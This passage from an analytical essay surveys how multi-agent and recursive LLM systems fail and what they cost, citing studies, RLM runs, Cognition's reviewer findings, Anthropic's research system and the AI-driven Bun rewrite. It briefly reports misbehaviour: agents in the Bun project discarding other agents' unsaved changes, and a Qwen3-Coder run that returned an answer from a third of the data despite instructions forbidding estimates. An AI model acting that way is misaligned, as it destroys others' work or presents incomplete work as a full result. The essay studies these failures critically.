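The best-known catalogue of failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). Cemri and colleagues analysed 150 transcripts with expert annotators and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Their full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated transcripts from seven popular frameworks. The annotators' agreement was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Experts can therefore apply the labels consistently, but a consistent label may not identify the cause of a failure.

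The catalogue may also apply only partly to recursive agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the catalogue's transcripts come from systems in which agents share a coordinator and a workspace. According to the paper, three of the failures (losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps) depend on that shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. That seems right for the first two, at least between agents, but a single instance can easily repeat its own steps, as one of the RLM runs below did.

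A larger study looks at debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, collected 3,211 debates that went on for more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. They compared these with 500 that ended with a right one:

| Debates containing this kind of error | Successful | Failed |
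|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Failure to correct a mistake | 37% | 94% |
| A wrong framing that persists | 8% | 60% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that agents in successful debates also make mistakes but recover from them. The first two rows support this. The row on correction is less informative, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct a mistake. The labelling also differed between the groups. A language model labelled the successful debates without knowing the outcome, whereas the labels for the failed debates came from summaries of how they had failed.

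Their comparisons between designs are more useful. On questions that require several facts, giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference, so a lack of evidence was apparently a bigger problem than the size of the team.

A parent agent is less able to catch errors than these debaters, who can read one another's arguments. It normally gets one answer from one child, so it may see no sign that the answer needs correcting.

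### Failed and wasteful runs of an RLM

In the appendix to the RLM paper, Zhang and colleagues describe several complete runs that show where information went missing. They chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs can't be used to estimate how common each problem is.

In one failed run, Qwen3-Coder had to list all pairs of users who had each asked at least one question of certain types. It sent the questions to child calls in batches of 100, collected the labels, found 131 users who qualified, and stored all the pairs in a variable. It then tried to return that variable, but the attempt failed. The model checked the pairs, printed some of them, and started again with new child calls, repeating the process several more times. When the harness finally prompted it for an answer, the root model wrote one out itself instead of returning the stored list, and the answer was wrong.

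As far as the transcript shows, the children had completed their subtasks. The root had the answer in a variable, but it was lost in the last step and didn't reach the user. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of training as an RLM and to a prompt they hadn't tuned for it. They also report that models sometimes submitted a plan as their final answer. If a child does this, its parent receives the plan instead of a result.

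In a second run, Qwen3-Coder reached the right answer wastefully. It had to determine whether one type of question was more common than another in a list of 3,182 questions, and the instructions forbade estimating. It wrote a function that made a separate call for every line. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 made about ten calls on simple tasks like this.

The printed code has another flaw, which Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. It stops after about 1,000 questions, so the model's answer was an estimate from less than a third of the list. If a child had returned the final answer, "less common than", the parent could not have detected the omission from that answer alone.

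### Sub-tasks that have to agree

Some runs fail even though each instruction and each answer is sound on its own. Suppose two child agents edit the same shopping program at the same time. One changes a function so that it returns prices in pence instead of pounds. The other writes an invoice page that uses the function's prices and assumes they are in pounds. Together, the two edits produce invoices a hundred times too large.

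The parent could not have passed on the decision about pence, because it had not yet been made when the children started. In the examples of the stick and the planks, by contrast, the parent had the missing fact and could have passed it on.

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argues against dividing work among agents, mainly because of this problem. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his example, two children are building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. The first misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original.

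Yan recommends sharing the root's full history with both children. Copying only the root's task into their instructions might prevent this particular misunderstanding, but he notes that a real task usually emerges from a long conversation, in which any detail may affect how a child should interpret its part. Even with the full history, two children working in parallel may choose different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. He argues that each action involves decisions the agent never states, and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. His default is a single agent that works through the task in order, with another model to compress its history if the task is very long.

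The argument is plausible, but it rests on the company's experience and an invented example. Children that run on the same model will also tend to make the same unstated choices, though this may not help enough. If two children agree on each of twenty independent decisions 95% of the time, they agree on all twenty only 36% of the time.

Ten months later, Yan had partly changed his mind. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition now uses several agents on one task, usually with only one writing code while the others advise or check. He still sees little real use of many agents writing in parallel. Devin can also act as a manager that splits up a large task and starts child Devins. This took considerable effort to get working, because managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well and wrote them as if the children had the same context.

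One of the company's findings goes against the earlier advice to share everything. A separate agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. Yan reports that the review works best when the reviewer starts without the coding agent's context. The reviewer then has to work out what the program does from the code itself, and it can flag choices that the coding agent accepted without checking, including bad ones the user asked for. The coding agent, which has the full context, decides which findings to act on.

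By contrast, Cognition found that passing on the whole context usually helps when a weaker model asks a stronger one for advice. The difference makes sense, since an adviser needs to understand the situation, while a checker benefits from not sharing the coder's assumptions. But these findings come from Cognition's practical experience, and Yan gives no figures comparing reviewers or advisers with and without shared context.

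### Which remedies have been tested

The simplest remedy is to let every child read the original task. Yang and colleagues proved that this doesn't reduce the power of unlimited recursion, but not that it helps. Sun and colleagues' context-folding agent goes further by starting each branch with the parent's text. It did well against a single agent, but that comparison doesn't show how it would have done if the branches had started empty. Sharing text with children also gives up some of the benefit of a short context.

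Another option, which the same theorem allows for, is to keep the child's question next to the answer in the parent's text. This should help the parent detect an answer that doesn't fit the question. Harnesses in which the parent writes its requests as code keep the question automatically. No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of keeping it.

Giving children better instructions has been tested only indirectly. The hints to the root that raised the RLM's score on LongCoT-mini included making every child's prompt self-contained, by copying the sub-question word for word and adding any earlier results it depends on. But they also included working out which sub-problems depend on which and verifying each answer before using it, so the gain can't be credited to the self-contained prompts alone.

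Structured answers have more direct support. In a successful run from the RLM paper, GPT-5 had to find the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival's thirteenth anniversary. After a child returned a candidate name, the root's next prompt requested the year, whether the article confirmed the thirteenth anniversary, the name of the pageant and the winner's full name. A parent can check such an answer against the question's conditions, which it can't do with a bare name. Chu and Shen's result of 60 correct cases against 44 shows how much the right fields can matter, although a program chose the fields in that experiment. A parent that delegates an open research question often can't specify in advance which details it will need.

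Shared files let a parent look up what a child's message left out. In the crafting game, the shared inventory serves this purpose, but every agent behind the strong results had it, so those results don't show how much it contributed. Sharing also creates conflicts. The child that makes the stick can use up its parent's planks only because it has access to them. Cognition's rule that many agents can read but only one can write avoids most such conflicts, but it rules out parallel work on the code.

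None of these remedies lets a child learn what its sibling has just discovered. Yan lists this among the unsolved problems at Cognition, where child agents don't pass messages on by default. With plain call and return, a discovery reaches the parent only when the child that made it finishes, and by then the siblings may have finished too. If the children run one after another, the parent can include each discovery in the next child's instructions, but the work takes longer.

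## What recursion costs, in experiments and in deployed systems

A recursive agent can finish sooner than a single agent even if it takes more steps, and it can cost more even if it processes fewer tokens. Its total work depends on how many instances the tree contains, and its running time depends on how many of them must wait for one another. Its price also depends on how much text the instances read for the first time. In experiments, trained recursive agents saved time on deep crafting tasks, whose parts are largely independent, but took far longer than single agents on research questions, where each step needs the one before. The deployed systems with published details delegate to many agents, but only one level deep.

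### Total work and waiting time

If every instance starts *b* children, down to *d* levels below the root, the tree contains

(*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1)

instances. With two children each and ten levels, that makes 2,047. An eleventh level brings the total to 4,095.

Running time depends on the longest chain of instances that have to wait for one another. Suppose each instance does one minute of work itself. If all children run in parallel, the tree of 2,047 instances finishes in 11 minutes, because the longest path from root to leaf has 11 instances. This requires running 1,024 leaves at once. If only 16 instances can run at once, the tree takes at least 128 minutes, and if only one can run at a time, it takes 2,047 minutes, or about 34 hours.

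Lumer and colleagues note that in their harness, a parent agent that waits for all its children has to wait for the slowest one. If each of 22 children independently has a 5% chance of getting stuck, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them delays the parent.

### Splitting a text once, and solving the same task twice

Recursion takes relatively little compute when the root splits a long document only once. Each part goes to one child, so the total number of tokens processed grows in proportion to the document's length. The token counts that Gandhi and colleagues give for the game transcripts of Oolong-Real fit this closely. Their recursive agent processed about 147,000 tokens for transcripts averaging 55,000, 308,000 for those averaging 118,000, and 464,000 for those averaging 175,000, or about 2.6 to 2.7 tokens per token of transcript at every length.

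Splitting more finely adds overhead because every child must read its instructions and any shared background. If a document has *L* tokens and each of *k* children reads *S* tokens of shared material, the children read *L* + *kS* tokens in total. Lumer and colleagues describe a document of 536,000 tokens with 1,772 entries and one child per entry. If each child needed 5,000 tokens of shared material, the children would read 8.9 million tokens of it, over 16 times the length of the document. Lumer and colleagues name this rereading as their main recurring cost. They suggest caching, in which the provider keeps the processed form of a repeated opening passage and charges less for it, but they did not measure the token use or running time of their GPT-5 runs.

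The number of instances can grow exponentially when sub-tasks overlap. If the earlier tree of 2,047 instances had only two different sub-tasks at each level below the root, and every parent needed both, the instances would solve only 21 different tasks. A harness that stored and reused each answer would need only 21 instances.

In their hints for long reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues instruct their RLM's root to keep every verified answer in a dictionary that lasts for the whole run. One way they recommend verifying an answer is to ask a second model independently, which doubles the calls for that answer.

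Stored answers help only if the harness can detect that two requests are the same, which is easy for board-game positions but hard for research questions that are worded differently. Children that run in parallel may also start on the same sub-task before either has an answer to store. A wrong stored answer reaches every parent that retrieves it.

Stored answers are useless in crafting because planks can be used only once. An agent making ten signs can still save work by asking one child agent for 60 planks instead of asking ten for six each.

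### Measured steps, time and tokens

Gandhi and colleagues compared the running costs of their trained agents on tasks that both agents solved, or, for Oolong-Real, on which both scored above zero. Each cell gives the single agent's average first and the recursive agent's second:

| | Steps | Seconds | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, depth 2–3 | 11 / 21 | 6.6 / 8.8 | 25K / 34K |
| Crafting, depth 4–6 | 60 / 109 | 38.1 / 20.9 | 775K / 181K |
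| Crafting, depth 7–9 | 252 / 694 | 180.0 / 73.3 | 8,619K / 1,225K |
| Oolong-Real | 7.1 / 61.5 | 12.6 / 175.4 | 15K / 325K |
| DeepDive (web research) | 5.2 / 121.2 | 13.3 / 233.0 | 20K / 561K |

On the deepest recipes, the recursive agent took nearly three times as many steps as the single agent in less than half the time (9.5 steps per second versus 1.4). Most of the difference in speed probably comes from concurrency, since most of the recursive agent's delegations in crafting ran in parallel. Shorter histories may also make each step a little faster.

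On DeepDive, hardly any delegations ran in parallel. The recursive agent completed 0.5 steps per second, only slightly more than the single agent's 0.4, so it took nearly 18 times as long to complete 23 times as many steps.

Concurrency explains why the extra steps took so long, but not why there were so many. The single agent needed only about five steps for the same questions. The single agent solved 12 of the 50 test questions, so the comparison covers at most those 12, which are probably the ones where delegation could help least. A recursive agent that recognised an easy question would answer it directly.

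The same selection affects the crafting figures in the opposite direction. They exclude the steps taken in failed runs, and the single agent failed on 80% of the deepest recipes. If its failed runs were as long as its successful ones, it took about 1,260 steps for every recipe it solved. The recursive agent took about 790 by the same calculation.

The hardware also favoured the recursive agent. For crafting and DeepDive, Gandhi and colleagues ran one task at a time on a machine with eight GPUs, each of which could serve a different instance. A single agent makes one request at a time, so it presumably left seven GPUs idle. On a busy server, other users' requests would compete for those GPUs, and the recursive agent might save much less time.

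Whether the recursive agent would also be cheaper depends on the price of cached text. On the deepest recipes, the single agent processed seven times as many tokens as the recursive agent, but nearly all of them were its own history, which a perfect cache would already hold. The recursive agent wrote 72,000 tokens against the single agent's 26,000, and read about 188,000 uncached tokens against about 1,000. If a written token costs five times as much as a newly read one, recursion is cheaper when a cached token costs more than about 5% of a newly read one. At 10%, the recursive agent costs about a third less. If cached text were free, the recursive agent would cost four times as much as the single agent.

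On Oolong-Real, the trained recursive agent scored 0.320 in about 60 steps, while a fixed pipeline called chain-of-agents scored 0.203 in an average of 5.5 steps. In that pipeline, each worker reads one piece of the transcript and passes a summary to the next.

### The spread of costs in an RLM

For models that nobody trained to delegate, averages hide most of what matters about cost. Zhang and colleagues report the average cost per query in dollars, with the standard deviation, which measures how far individual queries typically lie from the average:

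| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.13 ± 0.07 | – | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| Depth 0 (code only) | 0.18 ± 0.56 | 0.44 ± 0.90 | 0.37 ± 0.42 | 0.69 ± 1.16 |
| Depth 1 | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 1.22 | 0.43 ± 0.85 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
| Depth 2 | 0.15 ± 0.30 | 0.55 ± 0.69 | 1.10 ± 3.25 | 0.33 ± 0.44 |
| Depth 3 | 0.15 ± 0.27 | 0.51 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.54 | 0.39 ± 0.32 |

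In most table cells for the RLM, the standard deviation of the cost is larger than the average, because most queries are cheap and a few long runs are very expensive. Zhang and colleagues found that the median RLM run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, although the RLM cost more on average. For example, if 95 of 100 queries cost 10 cents and the other five cost $4 each, the median is 10 cents but the average is about 30 cents. Anyone who deploys such a system therefore needs a spending or time limit for each query.

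Allowing more levels did not steadily raise the cost, since the maximum depth is only a limit that the model need not reach. The jump to $1.10 at depth 2 on OOLONG may come from a few runs. With 50 tasks and a spread of $3.25, the difference from depth 1 could easily be chance. The identical depth-3 figures for BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG may be a coincidence or a copying error.

An RLM can also save money by not reading everything. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reading all the documents for one BrowseComp-Plus question with GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75, whereas the depth-1 RLM cost $0.99. The saving was larger with Qwen3-Coder, where an agent that summarised the documents as it read them cost $8.98 per question and the depth-1 RLM cost $0.84.

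In correct runs on OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 calls, far more than GPT-5. Qwen3-Coder's failed attempt to list pairs of users cost $1.12, including restarts.

Making calls one after another, as the RLM in these experiments always did, also slowed that run. The code sent 794 lines to a model in eight calls of up to 100 lines each, which took 77 seconds. In parallel, the same calls might have finished in about ten seconds.

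Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* reports the sharpest rise in running time, from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds per query. DeepSeek v3.2 took 3.6 seconds to find one phrase when it read the text directly, without any harness. In the RLM harness, the same task took 89.3 seconds at depth 1, about 25 times as long, and 344.5 seconds at depth 2, about four times as long again. The model solved this task every time without the harness, so the extra time was wasted.

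DeepSeek took longer at depth 2 than at depth 1, even though its average token use on that task fell from 25,200 to 20,100. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early and others got stuck in loops of successive calls. In one OOLONG query at depth 2, DeepSeek took over 12 minutes to produce 11,715 tokens. The exact ratios mean little because there were so few queries, and they went through commercial services whose response times vary.

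Training can make recursion faster. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, on example runs. It was then more than three times as fast in the harness as it had been before training, because it made fewer mistakes. The training took 48 GPU-hours on H100s.

### Anthropic's research system

Company reports can show that delegation is feasible on large, practical tasks. But they are weak evidence of generalisation, because outsiders don't know which tasks the models were trained on, and companies are more likely to write about projects that worked.

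Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature of Claude, the company's language model, that answers research questions by searching the web and the user's documents. A lead agent plans the work and starts sub-agents, typically three to five at a time, which search in parallel and return their findings. Another agent then matches the claims in the finished report to sources. The system as described has only one level of delegation, because sub-agents don't start sub-agents of their own.

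In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat. A multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although the two probably handle different questions. Running sub-agents in parallel, and letting each use at least three tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. This is plausible because three sub-agents with three tools each can run nine searches at once.

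Unlike most company reports, Anthropic's includes a single-agent comparison. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, the system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. The comparison does not appear to hold token use equal, and Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

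Developers at the company made many of the decisions that Gandhi and colleagues left to training. Early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, so the developers wrote rules into the prompt that called for one agent for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Short instructions also led to wasted work. When several sub-agents researched the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis and two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

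The developers checked quality with human testers and an LLM judge that scored accuracy, citations and completeness. The testers noticed that the system preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, a fault the automated tests had missed. The lead agent can't redirect its sub-agents while they work, and one slow search can hold up the whole system.

Anthropic warned in 2025 that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, but coding agents now delegate anyway. Gandhi and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as having parallel sub-agents, but do not list them as tested beyond one level of delegation. They mark it as unknown whether reinforcement learning taught the models in these systems to delegate. A newer Claude Code feature, dynamic workflows, lets the agent write a script that starts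 many sub-agents. The supervision, checks and cost then depend on the project.

### Rewriting Bun

The best-documented such project is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator did this with about 50 dynamic workflows over 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

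The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. In the trial run, one agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. If every file had its own four agents, the translation alone took about 5,800 instances, nearly three times as many as the binary tree with ten levels. But all of them were one level below the script. The project was large because it had many parts of similar size rather than parts nested within parts.

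Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, read the resulting guides, and tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output, and when he found a problem he had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand.

Within about two minutes, agents that shared a copy of the project were using commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes, including those of other agents. This resembles the child that uses up its parent's planks. A separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and eventually ran four copies with 16 agents each.

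Reviewing agents, the compiler and Bun's existing test suite all caught errors. Each reviewing agent received only the changed code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, reviewers found code that compiled but would have freed the same piece of memory twice. Few projects start with a test suite as thorough as Bun's, which has a million assertions. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it worked equally well for the old program and the new one.

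The parallel part of the work was quick. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished the first draft in about two days, but none of it compiled. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. The remaining work, mostly making the commands work, passing the tests and cleaning up, took more than eight of the 11 days. Much of it concerned how the parts fit together, so adding more translators would have saved little time.

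According to Sumner's figures, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the work up to the merge took 5.9 billion tokens of newly read input, 72 billion tokens read from the cache and 690 million tokens of output. The estimated cost at standard prices was $165,000, or about 31 cents per line of the original code, not counting Sumner's time. The agents wrote roughly 1,300 tokens for each of those lines, many times the length of a line of code, so most of the output must have gone into planning, reviewing and repairs.

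Sumner states that Claude Code has run on the translated version of Bun since a release of 17 June, and Willison found a matching version number, unreleased at the time, in his own installation. This confirms that Anthropic ships the translation, but it doesn't show how many faults remain in it.

Sumner compares the project with a year's work by a small team of engineers, not with a single agent's work. At the same speed per agent, one agent would have needed about four months for the draft that 64 produced in two days, so delegation saved time. It may not have improved the code, because a single agent could have used the same reviewers, compiler and tests.
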